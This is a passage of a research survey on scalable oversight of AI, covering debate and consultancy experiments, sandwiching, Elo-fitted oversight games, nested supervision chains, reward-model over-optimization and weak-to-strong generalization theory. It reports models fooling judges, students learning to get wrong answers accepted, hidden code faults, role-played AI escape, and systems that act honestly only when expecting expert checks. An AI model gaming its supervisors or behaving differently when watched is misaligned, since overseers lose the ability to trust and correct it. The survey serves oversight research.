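Recchia and colleagues next tested people who were expected to know little about the subjects. They asked 192 participants about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each participant answered four questions with two options each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right on exactly three of the four questions. Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer it gave.

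Half the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each option. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but they did help on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The second finding came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs replication.

Participants overruled a wrong answer and got the question right 72 times. In 20 of those conversations, the model had itself switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. A trend in oversight results could plausibly fail to continue for this reason, since better models may not contradict themselves in ways people can catch.

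A second study gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4 and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Their accuracy was 74%, or 73% if they also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. GPT-4's own accuracy was 75%. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. This group was too small to show that seeing the answer did harm, but the answer clearly didn't help much.

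Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who checks those may become more confident in the whole answer. The effect persisted in a second group of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Extra time strengthened mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones here, whereas it would be the natural remedy for a reviewer who simply had too much to read.

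### Debate over a hidden text

In a debate, each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the supervisor doesn't have to find them alone. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software certified as genuine. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

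For comparison, the researchers ran sessions of what they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to someone who can't check its answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same dataset but replaced the human debaters with language models. Both people and language models served as judges.

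| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Not reported | 74% | 84% | Not reported |
| Human judges, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| AI judges, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges in both studies, and by 22 with AI judges. Earlier work estimated that people who had read the story would score 89%, and the human judges in the second study came close to that. Khan and colleagues expect readers' true score to be higher, because they kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Debate recovered 97% of the gap between unaided judges and readers if readers would score 89%, or 70% of it if they would score 100%.

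When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they hadn't prompted it well enough.

### Gaps in information and gaps in reasoning

The judges in both studies were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the story. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so the judges as a group reasoned as well as the debaters. Khan and colleagues likewise describe their AI judges as lacking information but otherwise as capable as the debaters. They acknowledge that future models may also surpass their supervisors in other ways.

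Debaters can close an information gap by passing the information on. Michael and colleagues note that with unlimited rounds, the debaters could reveal the entire story and no gap would remain. They therefore charged the judge for each extra round. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Moving from 80% to 90% on the correct answer adds 0.17 to the score, which is worth three more rounds but not four.

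Showing a judge more of the text doesn't close a reasoning gap. If the judge can't follow a proof, seeing every line of it won't help. A debater may be able to break the proof into steps the judge can follow, and some mathematical results on debate concern when this is possible. The story experiments don't test whether debaters can do this, because an ordinary reader can understand the relevant passage once somebody has found it.

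Khan and colleagues' results offer a hint about the role of the judge's reasoning ability. They showed the same debates to several AI judges, none of which could see the story, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate on every set. The weaker judges had the same information but made less use of it. Debate is also supposed to work because judging an argument is easier than producing one, but this isn't always true. According to Recchia and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one.

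Some newer experiments don't rely on hidden texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to higher accuracy in both groups, with the larger benefit among people with mainstream views. When they started out wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy also raised their confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0% against 9.9%). These judges had to overcome partly ignorance and partly their own prior beliefs, so the experiment tests debate under a more realistic disadvantage. It still doesn't test whether a judge can assess reasoning that is too difficult for them.

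Kenton and colleagues (2024), whose results Recchia and colleagues summarize, used weak language models as judges across a wide range of tasks. They compared debate with, among other things, open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers instead of one the researchers assign. Open consultancy is a much stronger baseline than ordinary consultancy because a capable model usually prefers the right answer. Debate did not consistently improve judges' overall accuracy compared with open consultancy. It made judges more accurate when the model was wrong but less accurate when the model was right.

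The net effect of such a trade-off depends on how often the model errs. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 10 points on questions the model gets wrong and lowers it by 3 points on questions the model gets right. Debate then improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 23% of the time. As models become more accurate, debate would seem to stop working, even if it still caught the same share of errors. Accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong matters more for oversight, and an overall score hides it.

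Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al. don't qualify, because their consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time by design, so a judge who always deferred would have scored 50%.

### Whether stronger debaters help or mislead a fixed judge

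As in the model experiments, the most important trend is how results change when the overseen models improve and the supervisor stays the same. To measure this, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models and held a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They strengthened a debater mainly by having it write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive.

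Debaters did better when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall persuasiveness. Judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

The reason is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Let *w*꜀ be how often a consultant persuades the judge when defending the correct answer, and *w*ᵢ how often when defending the incorrect one. Since each case comes up half the time, the judge's accuracy is

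½ (*w*꜀ + 1 − *w*ᵢ).

If consultants become so persuasive that they always win, whether they argue for the right or the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. In a debate between two copies of the same model, general persuasiveness cancels out because both sides have it, and only the advantage of defending the truth remains. On the Elo scale, an advantage of 200 points corresponds to 76% accuracy, and about 350 points to 88%. Debate will work better at larger capability gaps if this advantage keeps growing as debaters improve, but accuracy will fall toward 50% if the advantage shrinks toward zero.

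The tournament supports the optimistic view, but only over a limited range. The strongest debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the judge, so no debater was built on a more capable model than the judge's. The trend comes from debaters approaching the judge's capability, and extrapolating it assumes that it continues once they surpass the judge. The questions also favored the honest side, which could quote the story to a judge who knew the quotations were real.

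Michael and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they compared student debaters with GPT-4. With the students, who were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In 46% of the judges' errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which more skilled debaters should do less often. In 52% of their errors in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and more skilled consultants should be better at this. These errors suggest a sensible explanation for the pattern, but the comparison covers only two skill levels. Recchia and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues, who treat debate as a rated game, found that the judges' win rate stayed roughly constant as debaters became more capable.

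*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It tested whether language models, with no opponent arguing the other side, persuade people more easily of true claims than of false ones. When people were unsure, true and false claims were equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident in the truth. People gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about one in nine initial answers was both confident and correct.

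The language models in that study were also more persuasive than the human persuaders, and arguing for the truth gave them less of an advantage. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. Another possible explanation they give for the result is that models may argue better for positions they are biased toward.

This is consistent with the debate results, because a lone persuader is closer to a consultant than to a debater, and Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants mislead judges. But people seem to resist a falsehood mainly when they already know it is false, and a supervisor of a superhuman system seldom will. In a debate, the supervisor would have to rely almost entirely on the opposing debater to expose falsehoods, and may not be able to tell which side has refuted the other.

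### Where the answer key runs out

The ability of whoever supplies the answer key limits the gap these experiments can test. For the story questions, the experts were people who had time to read the story, so an experiment on those questions can test only the gap between someone who has read a text and someone who hasn't. This remains true however strong the debaters become, because a careful reader can still answer the questions.

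Harder subjects raise the limit. Recchia and colleagues had specialists in law, surgery and Lojban write or check their questions, so their answer key is limited by what specialists know. But their participants lacked that knowledge, and much of the gap between them and the specialists consisted of facts they could in principle look up. Testing a gap in reasoning would require problems that the expert can solve but the supervisor can't, even with all the relevant facts. Competition mathematics or difficult code might work.

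The design is also hard to apply to disputed questions. The COVID-19 study used the scientific consensus as its answer key, which is reasonable for factual claims. But many of the judgments people would want from an advanced system, such as which of two policies is wiser, have no comparable key.

A longer series of sandwiching experiments would measure how well supervisors do at various distances below the best human experts. If debate worked equally well for schoolchildren, undergraduates and doctoral students judging professional physicists, it would be reasonable to expect it to help physicists judge a system better at physics than they are. But nobody could score that last step, and it might differ from the others because the physicists use methods that other people have developed and tested, whereas a superhuman system might use methods that no human has examined.

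### Whether the system expects the check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is deeply pessimistic about controlling superhuman AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal in 2021. He restated the problem as how people can safely operate a system that is more intelligent than they are and good at finding inputs that fool them. He thought sandwiching might offer a test. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easy-to-fool people, and harder-to-fool people could then check whether the researchers had succeeded.

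He attached three conditions to this: the system must not be able to fool the second group as well, the researchers must not try too many times, and the system must not anticipate that harder-to-fool people will check its answers.

A sandwiching experiment cannot distinguish a model that answers honestly because the oversight method works from one that answers honestly because it has inferred that experts will grade the results. The second model would answer differently if it expected only the non-experts to look. Both would get the same score, and repeating experiments with the same design would not tell them apart. Once the models surpassed all available experts, only the first would stay honest.

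Repeated attempts also weaken the test. When researchers revise their method after hearing the experts' verdict, they select for whatever passes, which may include ways of fooling the experts. Bowman and colleagues say that, in the long run, non-experts should succeed on the first attempt without feedback from the experts. Their own experiment did not meet this standard because it revealed the answers.

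The debate experiments partly avoid the problem of anticipation, because the researchers assign one side to defend the wrong answer. The debater doesn't choose whether to mislead, so that choice can't depend on who is watching, although how well it misleads still might. Recchia and colleagues note that a model may argue poorly for an answer it considers wrong, particularly if its developers have trained it to be truthful. The judge would then be more accurate than against a system that misleads people on its own initiative.

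Cotra acknowledged that her proposal didn't directly address systems that behave well during tests and badly afterwards. She argued mainly that milder forms of this behavior would probably appear first, and that encountering them would be much safer while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers have time to study them. Yudkowsky agreed that this early experience would be valuable, but he thought it impossible that people would find, in time, a single method that works at every level of capability.

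She also expected success to depend on many small decisions, such as whom to recruit as judges, how to train them and how to combine their verdicts. The experiments support this. Combining four people's answers raised accuracy on Bowman and colleagues' story questions from 77% to 86%. In a third of the human debates that were judged wrongly, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or right after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. Judges can learn to avoid this sort of mistake with practice, which is worthwhile at any capability gap.

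Failures at a small gap are also more informative than successes. The freelancers had GPT-4's answer, the internet and 20 minutes per question, yet they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The same procedure is unlikely to work on a model whose errors are harder to find. A judge's success on questions about a science-fiction story hidden from them is much weaker evidence that they would succeed on a problem they couldn't solve even with the whole text.

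## Fitted curves for oversight, and chains of small steps

Extrapolating from separate experiments requires a curve that connects them. Engels and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to fit one for oversight and used it to estimate how often supervisors would succeed at unmeasured capability gaps. They also calculated whether a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger model, would do better than a single supervisor facing the whole gap.

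### Oversight as a rated game

The researchers treat oversight as a game between a supervisor, the Guard, and an overseen model, the Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. In one of the games, the Guard wins if it spots a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program. The researchers paired 14 language models with one another in each game, with a few exceptions, and every model played both roles.

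They then gave each model two ratings per game, one as supervisor and one as overseen model, and chose the ratings that best fit the observed win rates under the Elo formula. In that formula, the predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings.

If each model had a single rating, it would always have an even chance against a copy of itself. With two ratings, the game can favor one side, and this determines whether chains of supervisors work.

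These ratings measure skill at only one game. To extrapolate, the researchers needed to know how that skill changes as models' general capability increases. They measured general capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. They admit this measure is imperfect, since the votes may partly reflect people's taste in style.

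The curve they propose has three parts. If *g* is general ability and *E* is the rating in the game, then

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is below a threshold *g*₁,
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂,
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is above *g*₂.

Below the first threshold, a player can't play at all. Between the two thresholds, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above the second, more general ability doesn't improve play, as with perfect tic-tac-toe players, who always draw against each other. Engels and colleagues tested this shape on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Models wrote programs that played the game against each other. All three parts of the curve appeared, and the plateau began once models had found the strategy.

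The plateau is a problem for extrapolation because it breaks the trend, and data from below *g*₂ can't show where it starts. The researchers chose between a plain line and versions with a floor or a plateau using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. If every tested model is on the rising part, this criterion will favor the plain line, even if the plateau begins just above the strongest model. Supervisors can catch up if the overseen models reach a plateau first, but they will fall further behind with every new generation if their own plateau comes first.

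### Slopes and predictions in four games

The four games gave different pairs of slopes. The last column of the table shows the estimated success rate when the target model is 400 general points above the first supervisor and the supervisors use the best number of steps.

| Game | Supervisor's task | Supervisor's skill, as general ability rises | Overseen model's skill | Predicted success at 400 points |
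|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 51.7% predicted for Debate is by far the highest rate, but it is only 1.7 points above what a judge would get by picking sides at random. In the other games, a random player almost never wins, so the 13.5% in Mafia may reflect more real oversight than Debate's rate does.

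The slopes are also less informative than they look. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The steep slope therefore mostly reflects whether models can do the task at all. It should flatten once every model can, unless stronger models also start to hide their faults better. A straight line fitted to the current data doesn't account for either change.

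In Debate, the slopes were favorable on three of the four question sets and mostly flat for both roles on the fourth. For Wargames, the paper describes the overseen models' skill as mostly constant, but Engels and colleagues say in an online summary that it rises, though more slowly and less cleanly than the supervisors' skill. Small disagreements like this matter a great deal when someone extends the lines.

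The success rates in the table are all extrapolated from fitted curves, not measured. The general ratings of the 14 models ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points, and a gap of 400 is almost 50% wider. The online summary extrapolates further, reporting that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which is more than three and a half times the widest gap in the data. In the paper, however, the success rate for Debate levels off near 50%.

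### When small steps beat a large leap

A popular reply to such figures is that nobody needs to cross a large gap all at once. People could oversee a model slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trust it, use it to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, but the idea is older. Recchia and colleagues trace one version, recursive reward modeling, to a 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues, in which models trained to predict human preferences help to train more capable successors. If each generation can oversee the next, oversight only has to work at small gaps, which are the ones researchers can test, but it has to work many times in a row.

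How well this trade pays off is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose both slopes are 1, so that each general point adds one game point in either role. Let *G* be the general gap between the first supervisor and the target model, and let *T* be the target's game rating minus the first supervisor's. With *n* equal steps, the overseen model's rating exceeds its supervisor's by *T* − *G* + *G*/*n* in every contest. Since every step must succeed, the chain succeeds with probability

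*p*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*T* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

For a general gap of 400, this gives:

| Target's game rating | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 below the first supervisor's | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| 400 above the first supervisor's | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | Under 0.1% |

In the first row, the game favors supervisors so heavily that one would beat a model of its own general ability 99% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the supervisor's chance of winning each step from 90.9% to 96.9%, which more than makes up for having to win twice. With more steps, that chance gets closer to 99% but can't exceed it, so the losses from adding steps eventually outweigh the gains.

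In the second row, the supervisor and the overseen model are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. No supervisor can win more than half of its contests, however small the steps, so a chain of ten contests almost always fails somewhere.

The same formula shows how large an advantage supervisors need for two steps to beat one. At a gap of 400 points, they must win more than 73% of contests against a model of equal general ability. At 1,000 points, 53% is enough. Small steps therefore help most when the total gap is wide and the game favors supervisors. For example, if supervisors have an 800-point advantage over models of equal general ability and the general gap is 1,000 points, a single step succeeds 24% of the time and a chain of five steps succeeds 86% of the time.

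Engels and colleagues found the same pattern numerically. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where supervisors gain skill faster than the models they oversee, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best at wide gaps. But the success rates in the earlier table were already calculated with the best number of steps, so nesting does not improve on them in any of the four games.

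Burns and colleagues found that their chess models did better when supervision passed through models of intermediate size, which gives some experimental support for small steps. But the experiment measured how well the final student played, and did not involve a model trying to defeat its supervisor.

Even a chain that usually succeeds may be too unreliable if developers have to use it repeatedly. If each chain has a 94% chance of success, the chance of getting through 11 chains without a failure is only about one half. Engels and colleagues compare their estimates with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the American limit of one reactor core damage event per 10,000 years of operation. A 94% success rate is so far below such standards that small improvements in the number of steps hardly matter.

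### What a chain assumes

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. When each step is reliable, this assumption can overstate the chain's success rate only slightly. With two steps at 96.9% each, the chain succeeds 93.9% of the time if the failures never coincide and 96.9% of the time if they always do. Independence gives 94.0%, close to the bottom of that range.

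A more serious problem is that even a partial failure at one step may lower the success rate at the next. The fitted curves describe supervisors that are trying to win. But in a real chain, the second supervisor is a model the first one oversaw, and it may have picked up errors the first supervisor missed. If so, it won't perform as well as its general ability suggests, and the 96.9% will be too high. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

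Work on coding agents suggests how much inherited errors can matter. *ChainSWE* (2026) had agents fix several bugs in the same program one after another. Of 663 failures on the second and third bugs, 318 (48%) were due to the agents' earlier work. The agents could fix those same bugs when the earlier repairs were correct. The share rose from 43% on the second bug to 52% on the third. Testing each bug separately would have missed about half of the later failures, though the percentages don't transfer to oversight because fixing bugs is a different task.

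Engineers usually limit accumulating errors by inserting checks along the way. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies a result by John von Neumann to chains of small language models. If several checkers examine the work every few steps and a majority vote corrects it, the error can stay bounded however long the chain becomes. This only works if the checking stage makes fewer errors than have accumulated since the last check. Such checkers seem hard to find in a chain of supervisors, because the trusted models are all weaker than the one that needs checking. A majority vote also corrects little if the voters make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found that capable models increasingly do.

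Adding layers doesn't help if each judge sees only the previous judge's report. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that later judges then can't have more detailed information than the first, because everything they see is a function of what the first judge saw. Nested oversight can avoid this if every supervisor examines its own student directly. But the people at the start of the chain still know the final model mostly through reports, and they don't learn what an intermediate model leaves out.

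The remaining assumption is that the slopes stay the same along the whole chain. Small errors in the slopes matter more as the chain gets longer. Suppose the fitted lines predict an even contest at a general gap of 1,000 points, but the overseen models' true slope is 0.2 steeper than the estimate. The overseen model's rating will then be 200 points higher than predicted, and the supervisor will win 24% of the time instead of 50%. If the slope is 0.2 shallower, the supervisor will win 76% of the time. Across the 274 points that the researchers' models covered, a slope 0.2 steeper would only lower the supervisor's win rate from 50% to 42%, which might be hard to detect in noisy data.

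An error of 0.2 in the slope is also easy to make with only 14 models. Given their general ratings, a scatter of about 58 game points around the line would give the slope a standard error of 0.2. A deviation that size would not be unusual for a single model, since it only changes a 50% chance of winning to 58%.

Taking small steps doesn't remove this problem, because the later steps are still far from the data. In the earlier example, where five 200-point steps cover a gap of 1,000 points, raising the overseen models' slope from 1 to 1.2 lowers the success rate from 86% to 73%, which nearly doubles the chance of failure. The chain is still much better than one large step, but it also depends on extrapolation. Developers could reduce the risk by measuring the slopes again at each generation, provided they can still score the contests.

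### Curves for over-optimized reward models

Another set of fitted curves describes what happens as a student trains harder against a flawed supervisor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this with reward models, which predict human preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's preferences, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones.

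The language model's true score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller reward model rated its answers more and more highly. This is over-optimization: the student has begun to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. To measure how far optimization had gone, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the true score *R* followed one of two formulas:

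- *R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one,
- *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are fitted constants, and this α is unrelated to the slope in the oversight games. Roughly, α represents the benefit of following the supervisor and β the growing harm from its mistakes. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gains are gone.

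Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict. A better supervisor can therefore withstand more optimization. However, these curves show what happens as one student is optimized further, not what happens as students become more capable and the capability gap grows.

Gao and colleagues did run one small test of student size, optimizing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started better and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that more capable students don't exploit a fixed supervisor any sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately and that the curves may break down once models are.

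The formulas have also fit results in related settings reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit those results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of supervision. They derived a limit under which the achievable gain grows roughly as

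√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of preference comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization has no more information to work with and risks exploiting the supervisor's errors. The limit also rises very slowly. When comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the original number.

They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation and log *M* explained 99.0%, which wasn't a significant difference. With noisy labels, log *M* fit very slightly better. The choice hardly matters within the data, but if the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log *M* predicts about 16% more improvement than √log *M* by a billion comparisons. An excellent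 fit therefore may not settle which curve to extrapolate. Here, theory and the results with larger reward models both support √log *M*.

### Small steps in reward modeling

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of small steps. Instead of optimizing against one reward model for the whole distance *d*, developers can divide it into *k* equal rounds, and collect new preferences and train a new reward model for each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score becomes

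*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

The benefit, β*d* log *k*, increases with every round but by less each time. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, and going from three to four adds 0.29β*d*. The researchers say the formula must fail for very large *k*, and they leave its assumptions for others to test.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. Over-optimization decreased with each round but remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains faded after the third. These diminishing gains resemble the formula only loosely, because the formula divides a fixed total distance among the rounds. Assuming constant coefficients seems to have been too pessimistic here, since the reward models became more robust as they learned from more data.

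Their results also bear on inherited errors. Starting each round from the original model was robust, whereas students that kept their training from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Combining the preference data from all rounds helped a great deal.

These conditions favor small steps because the same ground-truth reward model labeled new answers in every round. In nested oversight, the labels for later rounds would come from models trained in earlier rounds. An early mistake could then affect the labels as well as the student, and starting again from the original model wouldn't remove it.

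### Testing a curve on wider gaps

A good way to test whether a curve extrapolates is to fit it on small capability gaps, write down its predictions for larger ones, and only then look at the results. This is a better test than how well the curve fits existing data, which is weak evidence about extrapolation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends the same test for curves that predict a language model's training loss, with repeated runs at scales left out of the fit. It also shows that uncertainty about the slope makes the forecast less certain the further it is from the data.

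Such tests can work very well for training loss. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a formula to small models and predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model in the fit, to within 0.47%. But loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, each with a known answer. Oversight experiments usually have at most a few hundred contests per pair of models, and the opponent's strategy may change.

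Gao and colleagues tested whether their best-of-*n* formula could predict new results. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the outcome well. This is good evidence that over-optimization is regular enough to forecast, though on the formula's scale, *d*, the test reached only about 1.3 times as far as the original data.

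The reinforcement learning formula had an easier test. The researchers fitted its constants on low divergences and checked them on higher ones, but they had already rejected other formulas partly because those extrapolated worse. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the smaller reward model's own score, which their fits underestimated at high divergences. In practice, a developer would see only that score, because a true score requires ground truth.

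Neither test varied the capability gap. Wang (2026) came closest in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, training two small student models to solve grade-school mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. The judges rewarded answers that looked correct to them, and the students learned to get wrong answers accepted. Wang asked whether the gap between judge and student determined how quickly the students learned to do this.

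Most of the judges were stronger than the students, so on that theory a judge with a larger lead should have held out at least as long as one with a smaller lead. In two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How deeply a judge was eventually fooled correlated more strongly with how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (−0.69) than with the gap between judge and student (−0.30), but 12 combinations of judge and student were too few to formally separate the two explanations.

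Wang then tried to predict the results for three new judges before training against them. The test was inconclusive, and the measure that had looked best on the earlier judges did no better than the simpler one. The test also held out judges rather than wider gaps, and only one judge in the study was smaller than its student. Still, the results are a reason not to plot oversight success against the gap alone, because two supervisors equally far from their students can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled.

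Engels and colleagues don't report a test on held-out gaps, but their design is well suited to one. The easiest way would be to fit the ratings using only contests between models less than, say, 150 general points apart, and then predict the results of contests between models further apart. This would check whether the Elo formula carries over from close contests to lopsided ones. It wouldn't check the fitted lines, because the strongest models would already have ratings from contests with models of similar strength.

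A harder version would fit the lines without the strongest models, extend them to predict those models' ratings, and then have the models play against the weakest supervisors. The researchers ran their experiments between February and April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Running the same games with those newer models could show whether the 2025 lines predict the results at a 400-point gap, where the published success rates have so far only been calculated.

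## Mathematical results on how recovery depends on the gap

Unlike a curve fitted to measured gaps, a theorem covers every gap that satisfies its assumptions, including superhuman ones. A proof that weak supervision works could therefore settle the question of extrapolation if real models satisfied its assumptions. Some results show when a student outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learns from. Researchers have also tried to prove that a weak judge of a debate will reach the right verdict however capable the debaters are.

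### Errors the student can't copy

A less accurate supervisor can train a more accurate student. Suppose the right answers at three evenly spaced points are −1, 0 and 1, and the student can only fit straight lines. One supervisor labels the points −0.5, −1 and 1.5, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The line that best fits these labels runs exactly through the right answers, so the PGR (measured in squared error) is 1. A second supervisor labels the points −1.5, 0 and 1.5, with a mean squared error of only 0.17. These labels lie on a straight line, so the student reproduces them exactly, including their errors, and the PGR is 0.

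Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a general bound. Let *g* be the truth, *w* the supervisor and *s* the trained student, and let *d*(*a*, *b*) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Out of all the functions it can represent, the student picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. Charikar and colleagues assume that this set of functions contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. Then

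*d*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *g*) − *d*(*s*, *w*).

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is how far the student's predictions remain from the supervisor's labels after training on them.

The proof is short. Expanding the square gives

*d*(*w*, *g*) = *d*(*s*, *g*) + *d*(*s*, *w*) + 2E[(*g* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)],

where E is the average over the data, so the bound holds as long as the last term isn't negative. Suppose it were negative. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the student could move a small fraction *t* of the way from *s* toward *g* and stay inside the set. Its distance from the labels would change by 2*t*E[(*g* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] + *t*²*d*(*s*, *g*), which is negative when *t* is small enough. But then the student would be closer to the labels than *s* is, and *s* was supposed to be the closest function available. If training adjusts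 only a final linear layer, the student can also move in the opposite direction, so the term must be exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The student can represent the truth, so training on ground truth would bring its error to 0. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore recovers at least 0.12/0.30, or 40%, of the gap. A student flexible enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones, has a misfit of 0, and the bound then guarantees only that it will be no worse than its supervisor.

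The capability gap doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the result in two opposing ways. A more flexible student can get closer to any set of labels, so its misfit can only shrink. In the linear case, its error grows by as much as its misfit shrinks. But a student with a better internal representation of the data can also get closer to the truth. This matters in a second version of the theorem, which drops the assumption that the student can represent the truth perfectly. If the smallest error the student could achieve is ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε, plus terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1 before multiplying by any constant, which would cancel most of the 0.12 gain in the example. Halving the other terms takes 16 times as many labels.

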